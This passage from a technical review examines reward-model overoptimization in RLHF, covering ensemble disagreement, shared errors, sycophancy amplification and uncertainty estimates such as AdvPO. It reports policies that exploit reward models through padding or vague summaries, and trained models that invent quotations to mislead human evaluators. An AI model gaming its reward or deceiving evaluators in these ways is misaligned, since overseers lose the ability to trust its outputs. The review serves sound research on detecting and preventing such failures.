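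Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative methods reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, the ensemble methods with the small penalty remained stable.

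Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the reward models disagreed during training. When PPO optimized the mean of the ensemble, the variance of the scores nearly tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew by a factor of about 2.5. Under uncertainty-weighted optimization with noisy labels, it grew by only about 20%. Optimizing the mean therefore moved the policy towards responses on which the reward models disagreed, and the uncertainty penalty largely prevented this.

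This measurement is an average over the policy's responses, so it does not show whether the overrated responses caused the disagreement. The variance can also rise simply because the scores rise. If one reward model's scores increase more than another's for the same improvement, the gap between them grows as responses improve, even if both models rank every response in the same order.

The gold reward was also a learned model and could not reliably check facts. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single proxy gave a long, repetitive answer. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted policies gave more readable answers and named the same airport, but one placed it 43 miles away and the other 70 miles away.

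### Equally accurate models, different choices

Held-out accuracy does not show which reward models will be overoptimized. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward model with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, but some with lower losses were. Eisenstein and colleagues examined this on a larger scale by pretraining five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The versions of each size differed in their initial weights and in the sample of text they learned from. The researchers fine-tuned each version with five random seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

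The 25 models were nearly equal in accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 percentage points) and 69.2% on dialogue (standard deviation 0.6).

The reward models still selected different responses. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% of the time if they did not. Two random choices would match about 6% of the time.

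The researchers also had other reward models score the winner. The table gives average scores for Reddit summaries at the largest size.

| Draws (n) | Score from the model that selected the summary | Score from models with the same pretraining seed | Score from models with other pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
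| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Real reward models show the winner's curse. The selecting model scores the winner higher than models with other pretraining seeds do, and the gap grows from 0.27 at n = 4 to 0.53 at n = 64. Models with the same pretraining seed as the selecting model also score the winner too highly compared with models from other seeds, so they share some of its errors. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining. At n = 64, about three quarters of the apparent gain remains when models with other pretraining seeds score the winner. Some of that is real improvement and some may be error common to all 25 models, and the scores alone cannot separate the two.

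Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the current policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak. It was lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds than for pairs with the same seed.

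Two effects may account for part of that fall, and both would lower the correlation even if the other models' errors had not grown. First, optimized policies often produce less varied responses, and five similar summaries are harder to rank consistently than five very different ones. Second, the pairs included the reward model used in training, whose individual errors the policy was being trained to exploit.

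### Exploits that every model rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues next looked for ways the optimized policies had drifted far from both the SFT policy and the preference data. They trained some policies against an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and others against each member separately.

The doubling in the length of Reddit summaries mentioned earlier occurred after training against the ensemble, and length also grew substantially after training against each member. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Annotators had also slightly favoured summaries that reused text from the post, and after training against the ensemble the longest stretch of shared text had doubled. In another task, the reward models judged whether a summary was consistent with a news article. The summaries became shorter and dropped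 numbers, presumably because a short, vague summary makes fewer claims that could contradict the article. Every member of the ensemble produced this drift, and the ensemble did little better than single models on that task.

The rise in list-formatted dialogue replies is a slightly weaker case, because it was as large under only three of the ensemble's five members. The other two evidently rewarded lists less, so the members disagreed somewhat, and a penalty could have used that disagreement.

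These cases belong under "far and confident" in the table of four cases, though with the lists, only the policy as a whole has moved away from the data. The researchers also inferred the confidence from the shared drift and from examples, and did not report the spread of scores on these responses. Because the ensemble used the mean score, these runs did not directly test whether subtracting the disagreement would have stopped the drift.

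Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to how ensembles extrapolate. Earlier research found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a model gives two labels similar probabilities, but underestimate it far from the training data. Training a policy to raise the reward moves its responses away from the boundary, into a region where all the reward models may extrapolate the same trend, such as higher rewards for longer responses.

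This explanation fits the off-support account. But the data in the same experiments already contained a mild preference for length and copying, so the result partly supports both accounts of overoptimization. The error was in the extrapolation if annotators had a good reason to like slightly longer summaries, and already in the labels if they liked them for a bad one.

### How disagreement can rise while an exploit escapes

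Disagreement rose on average in both studies, but some exploits still got past the ensemble. These findings would be easy to reconcile if they concerned different responses. Responses that exploit an error peculiar to one reward model would raise the average disagreement, while those that exploit an error common to all of them would go undetected.

Reward models can disagree about how much to reward a flaw and still all reward it. Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points to a summary's score for every 100 characters beyond the lengths in the training data. Between 100 and 300 extra characters, the standard deviation of their scores triples from 0.14 to 0.42. The lowest of the five scores still rises from 0.8 to 2.4, and the uncertainty-weighted reward with $\lambda = 0.5$ rises from 0.99 to 2.91. In this invented example, optimizing either quantity therefore still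 favors padding, because all five models score longer summaries higher. The variance penalty would reverse the trend only at about 5,000 extra characters.

Disagreement also depends on which reward the policy is optimized against. A policy trained on one reward model can exploit that model's individual errors, and the other models will give those responses lower scores. Training on the mean score reduces the reward gained from such errors, and a penalty on disagreement reduces it further. The errors left to exploit are then mostly ones that the models share. Low disagreement on a penalized policy's output is therefore poor evidence that the policy has stopped exploiting the reward.

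Coste and colleagues judged ensembles more favourably than Eisenstein and colleagues did, and the studies' designs explain some of the difference. Coste and colleagues took their labels from the gold model and added random noise, so the labels had no systematic bias relative to the gold reward. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons. They also trained a policy roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues measured the gold reward during training. A policy measured partway through training may not yet have exploited the reward as fully as it could at that distance from its starting point.

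### Averaging or penalizing disagreement

An ensemble of reward models can improve results in two ways. Averaging the scores cancels some of the errors that differ between models, even if the disagreement is ignored. Penalizing disagreement helps further only if the spread of the scores identifies overrated responses. An ensemble's success is therefore weak evidence that exploited responses have uncertain scores, unless penalizing disagreement works better than averaging alone.

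In best-of-n sampling, penalizing disagreement between reward models made little difference compared with averaging their scores. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, Coste and colleagues compared the response an ensemble selected from 12,500 candidates with the one a single proxy selected. The gold model preferred the ensemble's choice 57.8% of the time when the ensemble used the mean score, 58.3% with worst-case optimization and 58.2% with uncertainty weighting. Eisenstein and colleagues got a similar result when their largest models chose among 64 candidate summaries of each Reddit post. Summaries chosen by the mean score of five differently pretrained models beat the SFT policy's summaries 90.0% of the time. The win rate was 89.5% after subtracting the standard deviation, 88.3% using the lowest score and 85.3% using a single model.

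Under PPO, the evidence is mixed. Coste and colleagues found clear gains from the disagreement penalty. With noisy labels and 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, uncertainty weighting beat single proxies 63.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found no consistent gain. The table gives the gold reward in their hardest conditions, with the smallest reward models and the weakest KL penalty tried at that size. A stronger KL penalty gave a higher gold reward in every case, so all these policies had passed their peak.

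| Reward used in training | Gold reward, dialogue | Gold reward, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −0.35 | −1.78 |
| Five models, same pretraining seed: mean | 0.04 | −1.31 |
| Five models, same pretraining seed: mean minus standard deviation | 0.24 | −1.19 |
| Five models, different pretraining seeds: mean | 1.22 | −0.82 |
| Five models, different pretraining seeds: mean minus standard deviation | 0.64 | −0.96 |

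Varying the pretraining seed helped far more than penalizing disagreement did. The penalty improved results slightly when the models shared a pretraining seed and made them worse when the seeds differed.

All of these experiments date from 2023 and used reward models of at most 3 billion parameters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) still describes ensembles combined with conservative optimization as promising. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data and found that they disagreed about the same responses on a public benchmark, which it attributes to limited data and randomness in training. The benchmark responses had not been optimized against these models, so the result confirms that reward models disagree but doesn't show that their disagreement identifies exploits.

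A 2026 comparison also found nothing clearly better than the plain mean. Afrin and Shihab gave five existing judges 32 candidate answers to each of 120 test problems from GSM8K. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Using the lowest score or the uncertainty-penalized score instead gave 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Only 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit from the penalty. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than one, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

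### Closer to the data, with more disagreement

Sahoo and colleagues reported in June 2026 that reward models disagreed more about responses closer to their training data, the opposite of what we would expect if disagreement measured distance from that data. This is why their experiment appeared earlier as the example of "near and uncertain". They optimized three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K problems, each with a different value of $\beta$, the setting that keeps the policy close to a reference model. The reward was the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models trained on different samples of general-purpose comparisons.

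As $\beta$ rose, the cosine distance between the responses and the average representation of the preference data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163. (Cosine distance is zero when two representations point in the same direction.) Disagreement between the reward models rose, mostly between the first two settings. The paper's measure of accumulated damage from exploitation rose from 31 to 43 and then to 146.

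The paper claims statistical significance for the last trend, but three conditions are too few to establish it. The evidence on distance is weaker still. Distance changed in the opposite direction from what the paper predicted, and three conditions have a one-in-three chance of falling in perfect order, rising or falling, at random.

The damage measure also has problems. It subtracts true accuracy from the proxy reward, after dividing each by its starting value, and counts only the positive part of the difference. A negative difference means that accuracy rose more than the proxy in relative terms, yet the paper describes it as the proxy overestimating performance. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the difference fell to about −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero, which would make the formula divide by about one ten-millionth. Such a run would register almost no damage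 for reasons unrelated to exploitation.

The paper's explanation is also inconsistent. The paper argues that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's output less varied, but the measured entropy was almost the same in all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof of this claim shows the opposite, that entropy rises with $\beta$. The introduction and conclusion both place the responses away from the reward model's training data, which contradicts the paper's distance measurement.

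That last contradiction might be resolved if a response can be near the centroid of the training data without being near any actual example. If the data form two separate clusters, the centroid lies in the empty space between them, so a response there would be far from every example. Sahoo and colleagues did not measure distance to the nearest examples.

A more basic problem is that, according to the paper's algorithm, the researchers measured distance before optimizing the policy against the reward models and recorded disagreement during that optimization. By then, the responses that drew more disagreement may no longer have been near the data, so the experiment does not establish that the reward models disagreed about any response near the data.

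## Errors that reward models share

Averaging scores and penalizing disagreement help only with errors that differ between reward models. An ensemble therefore gives less protection when its models share more of their errors.

### Shared and individual error

Once the constant offsets between models are gone, the score that model $j$ gives to a response is

$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where $q$ is the response's quality, $c$ is the error that all the models make on it, and $u_j$ is the rest of model $j$'s error. The shared error $c$ differs from response to response, so it can change which one wins. Suppose that $c$ and the individual errors are independent and average zero, and that the individual errors have the same variance in all $J$ models. The mean score is $R = q + c + \bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average of the individual errors, and its error variance is

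$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Subtracting the mean from one model's score leaves $r_j - R = u_j - \bar u$. Quality and shared error have both cancelled. Disagreement, taken as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, then has the expected value

$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Afrin and Shihab derived both formulas in August 2026. The table applies them to four models. Each model's total error variance is always 1, so its individual accuracy is the same in every row.

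| Shared variance | Individual variance | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.925 | 1.08 |

When the shared variance grows from 0.5 to 0.9, disagreement falls by four fifths, but the error variance of the mean rises by almost half. The ensemble with the lowest disagreement in the table therefore has the highest error variance.

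The last column gives the number of models with fully independent errors that would make an equally accurate average. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two models' errors, which here equals the shared fraction of the variance, the effective number is

$$J_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

It can never exceed $1/\rho$. With half of the error shared, 100 models are worth 1.98.

Selecting a response for its high mean score gives shared error even more weight. With normal distributions, the chosen response's overrating divides in proportion to the two terms of the error variance. In the middle row, shared error makes up half of each model's error but 80% of the chosen response's overrating. In the bottom row, it makes up 97% of the overrating.

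When the models' individual errors are normal and equally large on all responses, the differences between their scores are statistically independent of the mean score. Choosing the response with the highest mean score therefore doesn't change the expected disagreement, which is the same for the top scorer among a million responses as for the first one drawn. Coste and colleagues did see disagreement rise when PPO optimized an ensemble's mean score, so their setup must have differed from this simple case, perhaps because individual errors were larger on some responses than on others.

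Afrin and Shihab also proved that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the mean score of the response selected by best-of-n exceeds its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the error in the mean score. If each model's error has variance 1 and half of that variance is shared between models, this limit at n = 512 is 3.5 for one model, 2.8 for four and 2.5 for infinitely many.

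### What an ensemble's scores cannot show

It would help to know which row of the table a real ensemble is in, but its scores do not contain that information. Afrin and Shihab prove this in a few lines. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each response and averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Now imagine a second world in which quality is $q' = q + h$ and the shared error is $c' = c - h$. Since

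$$q' + c' + u_j = q + c + u_j,$$

each model gives each response the same score as before. The mean, the lowest score, the disagreement and anything else one could compute from the scores are the same in both worlds, although the models are wrong about different responses.

Reward models' scores alone can't show whether all the models share an error. Suppose half of the answers to a question have a confident tone, and all the models score these answers 2 points above the others. Confident answers may really be 2 points better, in which case the models have no shared error. Or tone may make no difference to quality, and the models overrate confident answers by 1 point and underrate the rest by 1. The scores would be the same in both cases, however many models and prompts were used. A high correlation between the models' scores doesn't show that they share an error either, because good reward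 models should agree about quality.

Separating shared error from quality requires either a measure of quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the form the errors take. CARE, an aggregation method that Afrin and Shihab discuss, assumes that judges' scores depend on both hidden quality and hidden confounding factors, and tries to separate the two. The accuracy of its quality estimates depends on how well that assumption describes the scores.

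A small amount of outside information may be enough to prevent a collapse in accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model (the generator) was trained with rewards based on an evaluator model's answers to questions about the generator's solutions. Late in training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the generator had learned to make the evaluator answer "yes" about wrong solutions. When the evaluator was given the true answer for 1% of the prompts, training stayed stable.

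For most tasks, the only affordable outside measure is another learned model, which has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the outside measure is indistinguishable from shared error, because subtracting a noisy estimate of quality from all the models' scores shifts them all by the same amount. In the middle row of the table, using a measure with noise variance 0.5 would raise the estimated error variance of the mean from 0.625 to 1.125 and lower the estimated effective number from 1.6 to 1.33. If the outside measure instead makes the same mistakes as the ensemble, the shared error is underestimated. If its error were exactly $c$, the shared error would vanish from the estimate and the four models would appear independent. Eisenstein and colleagues probably encountered a milder form of this when they found less overoptimization with a judge trained on the proxies'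 own data.

Two outside measures can remove the noise, provided their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, which is hard to check. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K answers and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The judges tended to rank responses to the open-ended prompts in opposite orders, so at least one of them was a poor measure of quality there.

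### How many models a real ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab estimated the effective number of models in an ensemble of four existing reward models, two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. The estimate was about 1.6 on answers from one small generator and 1.5 on answers from another. These values imply an average error correlation slightly above 0.5, so adding more models with the same correlation would never raise the effective number above about two. They measured error relative to a fifth reward model, from the Llama family. Noise in that model would make these estimates too low, and mistakes it shares with the other four would make them too high.

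With 32 candidates, replacing one DeBERTa model with the ensemble of four reduced how much the selected response was overrated, from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The gap in quality between the selected response and the best candidate shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The single model was the same one each time, so these results can't separate the effect of ensemble size from the quality of the added models.

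Their second audit, the GSM8K comparison from the previous section, avoids both problems. It uses exact answers as the gold reward and averages over all possible panels of each size. Using five models instead of one reduced overstatement by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139), on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1. The gain in correct selections was only 0.028 on the same scale, partly because an ensemble can reduce the inflated scores of top-ranked wrong answers and still rank them at the top.

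No weighting rule clearly beat the plain mean on quality. Afrin and Shihab tried weights based on the estimated covariance of the errors, which gave 10.8% correct selections against 10.0% for the mean, and CARE, which gave 9.2%. About 37% of the test problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates, so every rule missed most of the available gain. For any weights $w_j$ that sum to one, the weighted score is

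$$\sum_j w_j r_j = q + c + \sum_j w_j u_j,$$

and the shared error comes through in full.

Larger panels of stronger models give similar numbers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority verdict of 100 people counted as correct. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Five of them were already equivalent to almost 2.0. On pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the nine were equivalent to 2.0.

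All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9%) were wrong. No threshold on disagreement would have caught these errors, because the judges did not disagree at all. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though not always with the same wrong answer. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. About half of the wrong verdicts on those 51 items were "contradiction", although contradiction was the correct answer for only 16.5% of all items. The judges evidently shared a bias towards that label.

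Kohli also simulated judges that made independent errors at the same rates. Their majority vote was right about 94% of the time, but the real panel's was right only 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Standard methods for weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because a third of the items came from those that most divided the 100 people.

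*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure on far more models: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if each model picked a wrong option at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. But if a plausible option leads many models to the same mistake, it is still a shared error for an ensemble of those models.

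They then used one model's answers to grade the others. This marked shared mistakes as correct, which inflated the measured accuracy of models weaker than the grader. Similarly, if a policy and a reward model had the same misconception, the policy's ordinary mistakes would already score well, so it would not need to search for an exploit.

These studies measure ordinary errors on fixed sets of questions, and most of the models they tested chose or graded answers without being trained as reward models on human comparisons. The results make it plausible that reward models share a large part of their errors, but they do not measure how much of the error on optimized responses is shared.

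### Where shared errors come from

Reward models can share an error that comes from the pretrained network they all started from, the particular comparisons they were trained on, or the people who labelled those comparisons. The remedy depends on the source, and the table shows what changing each one should do in principle.

| Source of the shared error | A different pretrained network | New comparisons from the same labellers | Different labellers |
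|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Removes it, unless the new network has the same flaw | Reduces it where the comparisons cover it | Same as new comparisons |
| Chance patterns in one set of comparisons | Little effect | Removes it | Removes it |
| Labellers' mistakes | Little effect | No effect | Removes it only if they don't make the same mistake |

The most direct evidence is for pretraining as a source of shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that share a pretraining seed also share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect of common origin. On the larger leaderboard they studied, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by about 7.

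Yet average models with neither in common gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both missed, three times the chance rate. Different companies' models probably learn from much of the same web text, which may explain the agreement, but Kim and colleagues did not test this. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, their regression implies about 74% agreement for two models that are both one standard deviation better than average, compared with 60% for two average ones. If reward models follow the same pattern, better ones would make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors would be common to the whole ensemble.

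Chance patterns in the comparisons are harder to separate from the labellers' habits. A set of 50,000 comparisons may happen to contain many good answers that open with a summary, and all the models trained on it would learn to favour such openings. Training one model on each half of the comparisons would expose this quirk, because the halves would differ, but not a mistake that the labellers made throughout.

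Labellers' mistakes are natural candidates for the "near and confident" case. The reward model learns such a mistake from responses that labellers judged, so the preference data must contain similar responses, and more labels with the same mistake increase the model's confidence. But a response that exploits a labelling mistake can still be far from that data, as the overlong summaries showed. A better candidate would be a flaw that a response either has or lacks, such as agreement with a user's false belief.

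### Agreement with the user's mistakes

Language models trained on human feedback often endorse what the user believes even when it is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes evidence that labellers contribute to it. Sharma and colleagues analysed a public set of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic and found that labellers were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. The association held after they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

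Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a preference reaches the policy. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they consider pairs made up of one response that agrees and one that corrects the user. Let $P$ be the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing response. With unlimited data, and if the Bradley-Terry formula fits the labellers' choices, the average reward for agreeing exceeds the average reward for correcting by

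$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P}{1-P}\right],$$

where the average runs over such pairs. If labellers prefer agreement 60% of the time in every pair, $B = \log 1.5$, or about 0.41. The reward model has then fitted its data perfectly, and any other model that fits the same labellers' choices as well will contain the same error.

Labellers can prefer agreement most of the time without the reward model favouring it on average. Suppose they prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the false belief there is dangerous. They prefer agreement 54% of the time overall, but $B$ is about −0.09, and the reward model favours correction on average.

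Optimization then amplifies the gap. Suppose all responses that agree with the false belief get the same reward, all corrections get 0.41 less, and the KL penalty has the coefficient $\lambda = 0.2$. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by $1.5^{1/0.2} = 1.5^5$, or about 7.6. If the SFT policy agreed 30% of the time, the optimized policy agrees 76% of the time. The KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.46 nats, less than that of best-of-4. The individual responses are no stranger than before, because the policy only gives one familiar kind of response more often.

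Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction of it. They took questions with known answers and either added a user's mistaken suggestion or had the user challenge the assistant's first answer. They generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it for each prompt. The reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then ran best-of-n with a standard instruction-tuned policy. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where endorsing responses had scored higher, and fell on the others.

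Some of this is probably due to missing knowledge rather than a bias toward agreement. If a reward model can't identify the right answer to a trivia question, it can't reward a correction for being accurate, so its score will depend on style. The experiment measured the scores of finished reward models and did not trace them back to the labels used to train each model.

These responses are ordinary for the starting policy, because best-of-n only returns that policy's own samples. Shapira and colleagues did not measure how far the responses are from the preference data. It is reasonable to infer that they are near it, because agreeable responses are common in human comparisons. The inference is weaker for the prompts, since few users write the benchmark's stock phrase about being unsure of a suggested answer. The evidence that the reward models are confident is also indirect. The share of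 prompts with a reward gap was similar across reward models, but the prompts themselves could differ, and Shapira and colleagues did not report how much the models' scores differed on the same response.

Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. The penalty is just high enough to stop agreement from increasing (0.41 in the example above). Developers need a reliable detector of agreement and must know which beliefs are false, but they don't need to measure uncertainty or distance. This is the kind of outside information that the identification limit makes necessary, although it covers only one known flaw.

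### Answers that persuade the evaluator

If labellers overlook an error, they may also overlook it when they evaluate the finished policy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in questions about long stories. They trained two policies to choose one of two answers and argue for it. One policy was trained on a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments, and the other on a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. People then had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, with the story available to them.

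After training, human approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and by 9.4 with the general one, while accuracy hardly changed. The main change was that people accepted more wrong answers. The share they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. The trained policies invented more convincing quotations and argued more consistently for the wrong choice. An experiment that used these evaluators as its gold reward would have recorded an improvement.

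On a programming task, acceptance of wrong programs similarly rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The reward came from two simple tests instead of a learned model, so this result is evidence about evaluators more than about reward models. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the policy's wrong answers misled people far less often.

The story experiment has serious flaws, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the story, only the question, the two options and the argument. The policy saw a version of the story so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. The policy could do little to find the correct answer and the reward models could do little to check it, so a persuasive argument was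 almost the only thing left to reward. In their rerun of the original set-up with the general reward model, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced the policy's base model with a newer one that could read it, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward rose. When they withheld the full story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but the original decline also depended on something else, perhaps the older base model. They reran only the experiment with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators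 often lack the time to check a long source.

On either reading, the experiment produced a shared error that no ensemble could have averaged away. Reward models that never see the story cannot learn which answer is right, whatever their seeds or pretraining, but they can all learn what a convincing argument looks like. The human evaluators had the story but not enough time to read it properly, so they made much the same mistake. The critique does undermine the claim that this happens in ordinary training, where the reward model usually sees the material it needs.

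The main results include no measurement of how far the responses were from the preference data, and this distance probably differed between the two reward models. The task-specific model was trained on arguments that people and GPT-4 wrote about stories. The policy was first trained to imitate human arguments of the same kind, so its responses may well have been close to that data. The general model was trained on chats about topics users chose. An argument about a story that is absent from the prompt may be quite unlike those chats. If so, the general model's errors would fit the off-support account.

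*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found the same combination of satisfied evaluators and less truthful answers in another setting. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark about advice to shoppers, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. These results compare ratings and wording before and after training. Such responses may be close to the preference data, since sales talk and vague wording are common in ordinary text, but that too is an inference.

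## Uncertainty estimated from a single reward model

An ensemble of reward models takes several times the memory of one, and disagreement among its members doesn't reveal errors they all share. Partly to save memory, researchers have tried to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model, using the features it computes before producing a score.

### Coverage of the last-layer features

A reward model computes its score in two stages. The network first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the feature vector $f$. The output layer then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so that $r = \phi^\top f$. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that the second stage is the weak one. The features come largely from pretraining on a great deal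 of text, but the weights in $\phi$ depend on the preference data alone. A score is therefore unreliable when it rests on weights that the preference data did little to pin down. Their estimate is

$$U = b\sqrt{f^\top M^{-1} f}, \qquad M = cI + \sum_i f_i f_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over all the responses in the preference data, preferred and rejected alike. The small constant $c$ keeps the matrix invertible, and $b$ sets the width of the confidence interval. The expression under the root is a close relative of the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point lies from a cloud of data.

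Suppose a reward model has only two features, one for factual detail and one for humour. Its preference data contain 9,999 responses with features (1, 0), which are detailed and serious, and 24 with features (0, 1), which are funny and lack detail. With $c = 1$, $M$ is diagonal with entries 10,000 and 25. For $b = 1$, the uncertainty is $\sqrt{1/10{,}000} = 0.01$ for another detailed response and $\sqrt{1/25} = 0.2$ for another funny one.

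If the detailed response scores 2.0 and the funny one 2.3, a lower-confidence-bound reward with $b = 5$ reduces the scores to 1.95 and 1.3, so the detailed response ranks higher. With $b = 1$, the scores are 1.99 and 2.10, and the funny response stays ahead.

The matrix also reflects which features occur together. Suppose the two features are now length and detail, and all 10,000 training responses have features (1, 1), so that they are long because they are detailed. Another such response has an uncertainty of 0.01. A response with features (1, 0) is just as long but has no detail, and its uncertainty is 0.71. Gao and colleagues worried about this kind of padding, and the estimate would detect it here, but only if the network represents length and detail separately.

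Uncertainty grows only in proportion to how far a response goes in a direction the training data covers. In the first example, a response with features (10, 0) has ten times as much detail as anything in the training data, yet its uncertainty is 0.1, half that of an ordinary joke. This low uncertainty is correct if quality is a linear function of the features. If quality instead levels off or falls beyond the range of the data, the reward model still extrapolates a straight line, so its reward is wrong while its uncertainty stays low. This probably happens with summaries that keep getting longer.

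The matrix can also overstate coverage, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Suppose both responses in each of 10,000 pairs contain an apology. $M$ then includes 20,000 apologies and gives an uncertainty of 0.007. But the comparisons contain no information about whether apologizing is good, because the feature cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A matrix built from the differences between paired feature vectors would avoid this mistake.

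### AdvPO

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, a score's error is at most $U$ plus a constant, with a probability that depends on $b$. The proof assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the true reward, so it allows for random mistakes in the labels but not systematic ones.

Their training method, Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), prepares for the worst reward model that the preference data leave plausible. At each step it averages the features of the policy's current responses and subtracts the average for a set of reference responses, such as the answers that annotators preferred. Call the difference $g$. Within the confidence region around the fitted weights $\hat\phi$, the weights that make the policy look worst compared with the references are

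$$\phi_{\text{pess}} = \hat\phi - \frac{b\,M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}},$$

and PPO updates the policy using scores from those weights. The policy's estimated advantage over the references becomes

$$g^\top\hat\phi - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}.$$

This is a lower confidence bound on an average, which is milder than penalizing each response separately. Ignoring the references, suppose that half of a policy's responses have features (0, 1) in the humour example and half have (0, −1). Each response has an uncertainty of 0.2, but their average has none, because an error in the humour weight that overrates one half underrates the other half by the same amount. The policy's average reward is therefore well determined, although half of its responses may be overrated.

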